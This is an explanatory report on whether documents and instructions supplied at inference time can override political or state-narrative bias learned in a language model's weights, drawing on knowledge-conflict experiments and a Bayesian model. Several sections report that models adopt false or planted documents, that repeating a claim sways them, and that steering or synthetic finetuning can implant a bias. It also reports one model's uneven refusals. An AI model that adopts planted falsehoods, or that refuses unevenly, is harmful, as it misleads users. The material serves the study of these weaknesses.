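# Can context given at inference time override ideological bias in a language model's weights?

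## What it means for context to override a bias in the weights

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many models lean towards one political side, or towards one government's account of events, because of how their developers trained them. Developers and users often try to correct the lean by adding material to the prompt, such as a document with the missing facts, an instruction to stay neutral, or the other side's arguments. How far this can work depends on how the model's weights and its context combine to produce an answer.

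A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. The context is everything the model receives at inference time, when it is in use: the system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the conversation), the user's messages, worked examples and retrieved documents. Context doesn't change the weights, so a correction that works in one conversation must be supplied again to work in the next.

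A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. A context–memory conflict occurs when the context contradicts that knowledge. Researchers who set up such conflicts often report a context-following rate, the share of conflicts in which the model's answer agrees with the context rather than with its parametric knowledge.

### How documents get into the context

The usual way to supply documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches them and puts them in the context before the model answers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that RAG is needed because a model's knowledge is frozen once training ends, and may be incomplete, wrong or out of date.

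Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval-augmented generation system cuts a collection of documents into passages, called chunks, and indexes them. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) describes a version in which a separate model converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that chunks with similar content get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the system may reword it or split it into parts. It then searches the index for the best matches, by embedding, by shared words or by both, and may reorder or trim the results. Finally, it pastes the chosen chunks into the prompt beside the question, and the model answers from the full prompt.

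None of this guarantees that the model uses the context it is given; Tang and colleagues list the failure to make full use of context among the known weaknesses of language models. In older pipelines, the designer decides in advance when a search happens. In newer "agentic" systems, the model's output determines at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often, so the same weights that contain the bias help select the evidence meant to correct it.

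Some of the evidence on overriding comes from methods other than prompting. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim, so that the model comes to act as if the claim were true. Researchers can use it to give a model a known bias. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text before the final answer. A trace is faithful if it reports what determined the answer.

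### How a lean enters the weights

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a large collection of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example dialogues and judgements from people or other models about which of two answers is better. Ideological bias can enter at either stage, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

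In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families. About 5% of the pretraining documents were politically engaged, and among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55, depending on the collection. In one post-training set the ratio was above six. They then compared each dataset's stance on eight policy issues with the answers of the model trained on it, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Most base models already showed this match. Eight issues is a small sample for a correlation, and Ceron and colleagues state that it does not establish cause.

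Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for attitudes to countries. They gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short stories about a clash between two countries, asked which country had acted more justifiably, and measured the probability of each answer. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China, while the post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. However, several of those models still ended near neutral, and six out of seven could be due to chance. Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may have leanings that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

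*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that biases appear very early in pretraining and then mostly level off. It largely studied social stereotypes, so the result may not hold for political bias. The three findings are compatible if pretraining gives a model a general leaning on domestic policy, and post-training strengthens that leaning or adds national preferences that the base model lacked.

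### Four forms of ideological bias

Ideological bias here means a systematic lean towards one political side or state narrative in what a model asserts, selects, emphasises or refuses to say. Context affects each of these four forms differently.

The clearest kind of ideological bias is a false or one-sided factual belief. For example, a model might repeat as fact a government's claim that no one died at a protest, when hospital records list hundreds of deaths. The best-known real case is models repeating Chinese state narratives.

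An answer shows selection bias when the facts it includes and leaves out favor one side, even if every sentence is true. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes an Alibaba model's answer on whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The answer dwelt on fairness and second chances but left out victims' families and deterrence. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also counts one-sided coverage as bias, even when each fact is correct.

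A model can also take a stance on a question of value. Schaul (2026) tested GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2026, for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The model endorsed replacing the electoral college with a popular vote for president.

The last form is refusal, which becomes political when it is uneven. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for a critique of Christianity and for the same critique of Islam. The model wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam, and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

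A document can contradict a factual belief in a way that it can't contradict a value. If a model would otherwise answer that nobody died, but hospital records in the context list 300 dead, one of the two is wrong, and a reader can check which figure the model gives. By contrast, someone who learns how much the death penalty deters crime has learned something relevant, but still has to decide how much deterrence counts against the risk of executing an innocent person. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, told Schaul that on most political questions one has to take the facts and then "add your values on top of them". A document that states the opposite opinion shows that somebody disagrees, and a model can report the disagreement accurately and keep its stance without making a factual error.

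The other two forms, selective answers and refusals, fall in between. A document can supply the facts that a selective answer omits, but it doesn't contradict the answer, because everything in the answer is true. A refusal contains no claim about the subject that a document could correct.

### Four tests of an override

Context overrides a bias when it removes that bias from the model's answers. A changed answer is only the first sign of an override. In an invented example, a city council is deciding whether to cap yearly rent increases at 3%, as a neighbouring city already does. Asked about the neighbouring city's cap with no documents, a model answers that the cap left construction unchanged and recommends that the council adopt one. A user then adds the neighbouring city's official evaluation, which records that construction of rental homes fell by a fifth and evictions fell by a tenth.

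**Does the stated answer change?** The user asks again what happened to construction, and the model now answers that it fell by a fifth. A context-following rate measures how often this happens. This is the easiest test to pass, because the model only has to copy the figure from the prompt.

**Do answers to related questions also change?** A user might ask, without mentioning the evaluation, how many rental homes the planning office should expect in the next five years if the cap passes, or whether a local builder should hire. If the model's forecast still assumes steady construction and gives no reason why this city should differ from its neighbour, the evaluation has changed one answer without changing the assumptions behind the others.

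**Does the change survive challenge?** Suppose the user replies, with no new evidence, that the figure sounds like landlords' propaganda. If the model immediately returns to "construction was unchanged", the new answer was not stable. But some models abandon almost any answer when challenged, so a fair test also challenges the original answer, without the document, and compares how easily the model abandons each one.

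A noncommittal first answer is poor evidence that a model's lean has gone, because the model may take a clearer side under pressure. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through role-played political dilemmas that pushed them harder at each stage to take a side. Their commitment to a stance, on a scale from 0 to 5, averaged 3.08 when the question was direct and 4.47 during the role-play. Their overall political lean hardly moved, with no model shifting by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. The study did not add corrective documents, so it does not measure whether context can override a lean.

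**Does the selection of facts change too?** The user asks for a one-page briefing for the councillors. The evaluation contains a point for each side, a fall in evictions and a fall in construction. A model could pass the first three tests and still open with evictions, give them two paragraphs, and mention construction only in a subordinate clause hedged with "may". Phan and colleagues stress that each such choice is defensible on its own and that the pattern shows only in aggregate, so this test needs many briefings on mirrored topics, while the others can begin with one conversation.

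The test uses two scores to guard against two easy ways of passing it. The first measures whether a model's rhetoric matches across a pair of opposed topics, and a model that hedges everything does well on it. The second measures whether the model gives substantive help on both topics, and a model that adopts whatever slant the prompt invites does well on that. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for matching rhetoric and 76.3% for help. An instruction to be neutral might well raise the first score by making the model hedge, which would hide its lean without removing it.

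These tests deliberately leave out the model's recommendation to the council, because a model that gives more weight to current tenants than to future ones can accept every figure in the evaluation and still favour the cap.

### The Washington Post test of June 2026

Schaul's test is a convenient measure of how much ideological bias there was to override in models that people were using in mid-2026. He took his questions from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and sent them to six models through an API, which lets programs query a model directly. The system prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and ruled out the first person and an essay title. A reporter marked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post then asked every model each question five times to check that the answers were stable.

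GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists left-only shares of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke". The share was 50% for Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab describes as built on conservative principles.

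OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is built to be objective by default and that it could not replicate the findings. Google could not reproduce the few one-sided Gemini answers, and Anthropic objected that the test does not resemble ordinary use, in which Claude has more room for context. OpenAI had estimated in October 2025, from its own evaluation, that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, so ChatGPT could still lean strongly to one side on political questions.

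*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an outside replication published on the forum LessWrong, got results close to Schaul's with his prompt. It then removed the constraints step by step. The last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excluded, for instance, whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

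| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul's result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, fringe questions excluded | 15.8% | 0% |

A few lines of context with no political content thus moved GPT-5.5 from giving one-sided answers about a third of the time to about 80% of the time. The 80% figure holds for very short answers but is a poor estimate of what a user with no word limit would see. In the last set of answers, GPT-5.5 mostly presented both sides but still leaned left more often than not. When AI graders rescored those answers for overall direction, including framing, weighting and conclusions, they judged 67.4% of GPT-5.5's to be at least somewhat left of centre, most of them moderately. They judged 81.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's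 to be even-handed.

### What would count as neutral

Calling any of this bias assumes a neutral answer, and there is no agreed one. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" for this reason. Their study instead measures patterns in the positions that models express. Across 43 models, they found that a moderate average often conceals strong positions that cancel out. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Context that moves a model's average to the centre may therefore have added a second slant without removing the first.

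A central score can also come from random answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) worked out the scoring of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, and showed that random answers average out at its exact centre. A prompt that only made a model's answers erratic would therefore seem to have removed its bias.

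Gemini gave both sides nearly every time in Schaul's test, and it was the only model to offer an argument for military conquest. The Decoder objects to this approach because the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so requiring models to present it would mean treating facts as relative. Hall, whose study found that users trust neutral answers more, accepts that neutrality can favour the status quo and that it should give way to some matters of fact or principle.

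Phan and colleagues try to avoid defining a midpoint by treating bias as inconsistency. A model may be harsh or gentle, provided it treats counterpart topics alike. This is probably the most usable standard for value questions, since it can be applied before anyone agrees on the right answer. But people can still disagree about which topics are counterparts, such as whether gun control and Second Amendment rights, one of their pairs, mirror each other. Grading can also vary. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, two AI graders given the same instructions rated pairs of answers differently when both sides got help but one side got the better-argued text. Claude, as grader, marked those pairs as uneven.

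## Experiments that contradict a model's factual knowledge

Researchers have studied conflicts between weights and context mostly with factual questions. These avoid most of the dispute over neutrality, because a document that names the wrong director for a film is wrong whatever its reader's politics. In the standard experiment, researchers ask the model a question with nothing else in the context and take its answer as its parametric knowledge. They then ask again with a document in the context that supports a different answer, and count how often the model gives the document's answer, its original answer, or neither.

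Some studies report the context-following rate. Others report a memorisation ratio, which leaves out answers that match neither source:

memorisation ratio = own answers ÷ (own answers + document's answers)

If a model repeats its own answer in 30 out of 100 conflicts with a document, gives the document's answer in 50 and says something else in 20, its context-following rate is 50% and its memorisation ratio is 37.5% (30 out of 80). The memorisation ratio leaves out the 20 other answers, so a low ratio doesn't by itself mean that the model used the document.

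### Why two early studies disagreed

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) created conflicts by replacing names in passages. The researchers tested T5, an early Google model that they had trained further to answer questions from retrieved passages. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. When "Germany" was replaced with "Taiwan" and T5 was asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, it still answered Germany. The study kept questions that T5 answered correctly from the unaltered passage, whereas the standard design keeps those a model answers correctly without a passage.

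Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that passages with swapped names were too clumsy to believe. When one passage named London as the capital of the USA but then mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered Washington. So they had ChatGPT write a new passage to support each false answer. One named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and placed the royal palace there. Models that had mostly kept their own answers when names were swapped mostly switched to the false answers when given the new passages.

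Later work often reduces the disagreement to two numbers. Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that Longpre's models kept their trained answer in about 47% of conflicts, while Xie's followed the document in about 96%. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA, a set of questions generated from a public database of facts. After reading only two fluent false passages, ChatGPT kept its own answer 3.7% of the time.

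The 47% doesn't appear in Longpre and colleagues' paper. Their memorisation ratios ran from 1.5%, on questions whose answers were absent from the training set, to 29.5%, on the training questions. Larger versions of T5 had higher ratios, and the largest reached 50% or more on familiar questions. T5 also often gave an answer that matched neither source. The two studies did disagree, but how much depends heavily on which of Longpre's figures one uses.

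Coherence is still a good explanation, because Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on the same models. Training matters too, since T5's memorisation ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6% when Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to its training data. A developer can evidently train a model to follow its context more, and presumably less.

Xie and colleagues' other main result, which gets less attention but bears more directly on bias, is that GPT-4 tended to keep its own answer when the context supported both sides. It did so 65.4% of the time with one passage for each side, and 50.3% of the time with two passages against its answer and one in favour. On the most popular subjects, with both sides present, it kept its answer about 80% of the time. The order of the passages also affected the results. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, kept its own answer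 in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last.

A 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues, cited in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026), tested models with real documents instead of invented ones. The models updated their answers more reliably than synthetic tests had suggested, but they were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the context. Fact-checks normally quote the claim they refute, so if this result holds for politics, a fact-check would correct a model less well than a plain statement of the truth.

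### True documents and false ones

The experiments so far don't distinguish between following a true document and following a false one. Someone who uses context to correct a bias needs to know what happens when the document is right and the model is wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured this separately in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with an excerpt from a real page that contained the answer. They then altered the excerpts to varying degrees, multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names slightly, heavily or comically.

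| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Followed a true document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The right-hand column is the most encouraging evidence in this literature that documents can correct a model. When the document was right, GPT-4o kept its wrong answer only 4.1% of the time. But when the document was wrong, GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the false one in three out of five cases, as the left-hand column shows. The models are from 2024, and the gap between the columns was widest for Claude Opus, the most accurate of them.

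Two patterns help explain the gap. Models followed the document less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their own answer. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the rate at which they followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. They also followed it less often when its figure was further from their own.

Both effects make an ideological belief harder to correct. A model's wrong answers about Olympic records are probably often guesses, which a document can easily override. A state narrative that appeared thousands of times in the training data may be wrong yet highly probable under the model, a combination that is probably rare among ClashEval's questions. The correction may also be large, as when hospital records put the dead at 300 and the model's own answer is zero.

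### What changes once the model has answered

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues that results in this field conflict because the experiments put models in three different situations. A model may read a single document, read a document that contradicts an answer already under consideration, or have a task that specifies which source to use. He tested this in May 2026 with 9,970 calls to five models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The 450 questions came from PopQA, 150 from each of three popularity bands, which he measured by monthly Wikipedia page views.

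One question asks who directed the film *Supercock*. The trained answer is Gus Trikonis. The contradicting document is a single sentence, which names David Nutter as the director. The question then appears in six forms:

- The model sees only the question. This gives the baseline answer.
- The sentence about Nutter comes directly before the question.
- The prompt first reminds the model that it said "Gus Trikonis", then gives the sentence and the question.
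- The conversation contains the question and the model's own reply, "Gus Trikonis", as an earlier exchange. The user then writes that a new source disagrees, gives the sentence and asks again.
- The prompt tells the model to answer only from the document.
- The prompt warns that the document may contain errors and tells the model to use its own knowledge.

An answer of "David Nutter" counts as following the document. The table gives the rates across all the questions, except in the last two rows, which come from a subset of 100.

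| Share of answers following the document | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document alone | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| Reminder of earlier answer | 94.2% | 98.2% | 97.1% | 70.0% | 80.2% |
| Earlier answer in the conversation | 85.1% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 72.5% | 53.4% |
| "Only the document" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
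| "Your own knowledge" | 7.6% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 50.6% | 70.8% |

Reminding GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer barely changed how often it followed the document, but placing the same answer in the conversation as the model's own reply lowered that rate by 14 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the conversation's structure alone. Some of it may instead come from the wording, because his two-turn template also says that a new source disagrees, which marks the document as contested, and his reminder template does not. DeepSeek's 53.4% needs a different caution because in about a quarter of cases the model gave neither its own answer nor the document's.

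In the two-turn version, the models switched to the document's answer less often when the subject was well known. Claude switched on 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% and Llama's from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini's fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%. (The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results table gives that figure for the obscure ones.) With the document alone, only Llama showed a clear difference between obscure and famous subjects.

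The study's main weakness is that the models often didn't know the answers to begin with. Without a document, they answered between 39.6% (DeepSeek) and 62.0% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, so in many conflicts the document replaced a wrong guess. Claude's results suggest that this doesn't fully explain why models follow false documents. When the prompt reminded Claude of its earlier answer, it followed the false document on 93.2% of the questions it had got right and 95.4% of those it had got wrong. The difference was large for Llama, which followed the document on 56.6% of the questions it had got right and 83.0% of those it had got wrong. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the two-turn version, where prior knowledge should have the strongest effect.

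The two-turn version is the realistic one for political use, because people usually paste in a correction after they notice a slanted answer, as the user does in the rent-cap example. They would probably get better results by opening a new conversation and putting the document before the question.

### Telling the model which source to use

Telling the models to use their own knowledge had the largest effect in the study. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly stopped following the false document, even though it was still in their context, while Llama and DeepSeek only partly complied with the instruction. This shows that even when a document changes nearly every answer, the trained answers can still be recoverable from the weights. If the same holds for biased beliefs, a later change in the prompt's wording could bring them back.

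However, the recovery was less complete than the paper implies. Under this instruction, Claude gave its trained answer in 92.4% of the cases where its answer matched either its training or the document. This rate is across questions, though the paper describes it as if it concerned the *Supercock* question. The paper's breakdown by popularity implies that, of 100 questions, Claude followed the document on 5, gave the trained answer on 61 and gave neither on 34.

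Sun and colleagues varied the task more systematically. They chose questions for which real sources support two different answers, and identified the answer each model gave consistently across several phrasings. For example, a model might answer that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then supplied a passage that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly (Mars's gravity made the grooves), or contradicted it absurdly (aliens made them at a dance party). The tasks were to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage only, answer from memory only, report both views, or answer from two conflicting passages with no instruction about which to prefer.

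Contradicting the model's knowledge lowered accuracy on every task except copying, where it had little effect. When GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, was told to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. When told to answer only from the passage, it also did about 31 points worse with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one.

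GPT-5.2 fell to 33.7%, while GPT-5.5 was nearly immune under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's study. The newer model may simply be better at following the instruction. The studies also differed in ways that would matter for political questions. Sun and colleagues used plausible passages from real sources that were longer than a single sentence, and their questions had two defensible answers. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned the model that the document might contain errors. An instruction such as "rely on established facts and ignore slanted sources" probably works least well when the slanted source is well written and the question is in dispute.

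Plausibility had a weaker effect when models were given both an agreeing passage and a contradicting one and were supposed to report both answers. All six models scored lower when the contradicting passage was plausible than when it was absurd. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 59.7 with the plausible passage and 66.6 with the absurd one, on a 100-point measure that combines precision and completeness.

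Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, which they used to grade answers against a key, sometimes marked an answer wrong because it conflicted with GPT-4o's own knowledge. In one case the passage stated that people can treat most sudden toothache at home, and recommended motor oil. The key was "yes", but GPT-4o marked a response that repeated the passage faithfully as wrong because it judged the advice dangerous. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In studies of political bias, a grader with a political lean could similarly mark an answer wrong even though the context had corrected its bias.

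### Strength of memory and wording of evidence

Page views are an indirect measure of how firmly a model holds an answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured it in the model itself. They asked each question in seven paraphrases, grouped the answers that agreed, and computed

memory strength = Σ (nᵢ/7) × log(nᵢ/7)

where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. Seven identical answers give 0, the maximum. Six that agree and one that differs give about −0.41, and seven different answers give about −1.95. The score measures consistency and takes no account of truth, so it would apply equally well to a firmly held false belief.

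All six models kept their own answers more often as memory strength rose. The effect was large enough that the results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Against a single contradicting sentence, GPT-4 kept its own answer on 13.3% of PopQA questions but on 50.0% of Natural Questions, which concern better-known subjects. A researcher who used only PopQA would have concluded that GPT-4 nearly always follows the document. On Natural Questions, Claude 3.5 kept its own answer only 2.0% of the time but chose "uncertain" 41.6% of the time. The same behavior in a biased model would only partly correct the bias, because the model would drop the false claim without adopting the true one.

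Li and colleagues then varied the evidence. A typical sentence stated that season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 15 episodes, while the model's own answer was 23. Repeating the sentence three times reduced how often GPT-4 kept its own answer on Natural Questions from 50.0% to 17.3%. Giving the sentence once with two paraphrases reduced the rate to 11.3%. Three sentences of circumstantial detail, such as the title and date of the first episode, reduced it only to 39.9%.

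Sun and colleagues got a compatible result when they tested explanations. They either added a rationale to each plausible passage for why it contradicted the model's view, or repeated the passage until it was as long as the version with the rationale. Both methods raised accuracy when the model had to answer from the passage. Repetition helped about as much as the rationale or more, and it interfered less when the model had to answer from memory.

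In both studies, repeating a claim several times moved the model's answer about as much as explaining it, or more, so neither study suggests that models weigh reasons as a careful reader would. Because a few restatements are easy to add, this is as convenient for someone introducing a bias as for someone correcting one, and political messaging is already repetitive.

### From film directors to political beliefs

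These experiments are limited because their facts are mostly obscure, easy to check and free of politics. Obscurity is the easiest limit to remove. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used questions in health, psychology and economics that demand advanced knowledge. They kept 86 that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then had another model write a document supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question. In a multiple-choice test, the models adopted the false answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude did so least. High rates of following false context are therefore not limited to facts that models barely know.

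Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the answer the model would otherwise have given. When Luo and colleagues used realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A user who pastes in a report and gets an answer that agrees with it usually can't tell whether the model checked the report against anything. The experiment included no political questions and used no system prompt. A developer might raise these rates by asking the model to flag conflicts.

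Context that can correct a biased model can also bias a sound one in the same way. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) put common misconceptions into the context, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A standard retrieval set-up then answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. On a separate set of documents with planted errors, instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to override the context where it conflicted with established facts raised accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. The same instruction could backfire on a model with a trained-in bias, because the "established facts" it relies on would include the biased ones.

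The misconceptions are more like widely repeated beliefs than facts about film directors are, but they test the wrong direction, because the document contained the widespread falsehood and the weights contained the correction. The training data probably contained the misconception many times as well, which may have made it easier for the document to override the correction. To correct a state narrative, a document must instead displace a claim that the training data kept repeating.

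Some of the findings should carry over to that case. A single coherent document will probably change the stated answer to a checkable question in most current models, even when the subject is political. The rate should be lower for claims that appear often in the training data, since separate studies found that models follow the context less when the subject is more popular, when the trained answer is more probable, and when the model answers more consistently across paraphrases. It should fall further if the model has already answered, or if the context also contains support for the trained claim. The size of the drop is a guess, because Jeripity Venkata's top band of popularity starts at about 2,900 page views a month, and a central claim of a national ideology is likely to be much better represented in the training data than most subjects in that band.

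Ideological beliefs differ from the facts in these experiments in other ways. Who directed *Supercock* has almost no bearing on anything else, so a model can adopt a new answer without contradicting itself. A belief about how rent caps affect construction supports many other beliefs, and none of these studies tested whether answers to related questions also changed. Developers also train models on how to handle sensitive political subjects, but have had no reason to train them to defend a film credit. Such training could make a model discount or refuse a document that it would follow on any other topic.

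Finally, most of these experiments score a single name, number or option against two candidate answers, which limits what they can measure. This scoring can detect a false belief and its correction, but not selection bias, because a one-word answer is too short to show what a model leaves out. It also can't grade an answer on whether a city should cap its rents, because that question has no correct option.

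## How context and weights combine: theory and measurements inside the network

The experiments on capitals and film directors show how often a document changes an answer, but not why one sentence is enough for some claims while a stack of documents fails for others. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation from probability theory. In their account, training gives a model a starting degree of belief, meaning only the probability it assigns to an answer, and the context acts as evidence that raises or lowers that probability.

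### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds:

odds after reading = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the weights. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the context if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Hospital records that list 300 dead are much more probable if people died than if nobody did, so their ratio is high. A press release that a government would have issued in either case has a ratio near 1 and should barely change the odds.

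Suppose training has left a model with odds of 99 to 1 against a true claim, and each document in the context is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the documents are independent, their ratios multiply. Four documents give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which is less than 99, so the model still slightly favours the false answer. A fifth document raises the product to 243, and the model then favours the true answer.

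Real models seem to get less from each further item than this calculation assumes, so Bigelow and colleagues add a discount. Their full formula is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples in the context, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and γ is the evidence in a single example. The exponent α sets the discount: at α = 0 every example counts in full, and at higher values each new one adds less than the one before. The term a·m is the effect of steering, with m for the strength of the added vector and a for the model's sensitivity to it. The model reaches even odds when

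N = [−(a·m + b) ÷ γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example above, without steering or a discount, the threshold is log 99 ÷ log 3 = 4.18, so the model needs five documents. Bigelow and colleagues fitted α separately for each model and task, so there is no standard value to use. At α = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, N documents count as the square root of N, and the threshold rises to 4.18² = 17.5. The model then needs 18 documents, and the eighteenth multiplies the odds by only about 1.14.

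| Documents, no discount | Documents, α = 0.5 | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 21.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 45.0% |
| 5 | 25 | 243 | 71.1% |
| 6 | 36 | 729 | 88.0% |
| 7 | 49 | 2,187 | 95.7% |

The probabilities in the last column follow an S-shaped curve. Without a discount, every document adds the same amount to the log odds, but that amount changes a probability near 50% a great deal and one near 0% or 100% very little. The first document in the table adds two percentage points and the fifth adds 26. An experimenter who stopped at two documents would conclude that context had almost no effect on this model, even though three more would have reversed its answer. Opposing documents lower the probability along the same curve, so one good document for the other side could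 undo a correction that had barely succeeded.

Steering changes the starting odds. If it cut the odds against the true claim from 99:1 to 20:1, three documents would be enough without the discount, and eight with it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas that the model rarely adopts by default, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each example in the context asked whether the model would say a certain statement, then gave the persona's "yes" or "no" as if the model had already answered. The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and measured crossover points at 0.97. The formula also fitted two other small models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which took on a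 persona after only a few examples.

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because a formula with four adjustable numbers can match many smooth S-shaped curves. The fit also used averages over 100 sets of examples, so it doesn't predict any single conversation. Very strong steering pushed answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect on one further model, Phi-4-mini. Every example in the persona tests pointed the same way, whereas a political question usually comes with evidence on both sides. The main limitation is that the study concerned personas, so applying its formula to documents about the world is an extrapolation. The study supports the general pattern well, with slow change followed by a sudden switch at a point that depends on the prior.

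### Why a value question has no likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is informative only when the document is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. For example, an official evaluation recording that construction fell by a fifth in a neighbouring city is more probable if that city's rent cap reduced construction than if the cap left it unchanged. The same evaluation can't by itself favour "the council should adopt a cap" over "the council should not", because the number of homes built in the neighbouring city doesn't depend on which is right.

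A moral realist, who thinks some value judgements are simply true, could object that thoughtful people's opinions are evidence because such people tend to recognise moral truths. But the size of the ratio would then depend on whose moral judgement one trusts, and the people in a political dispute usually already disagree about that.

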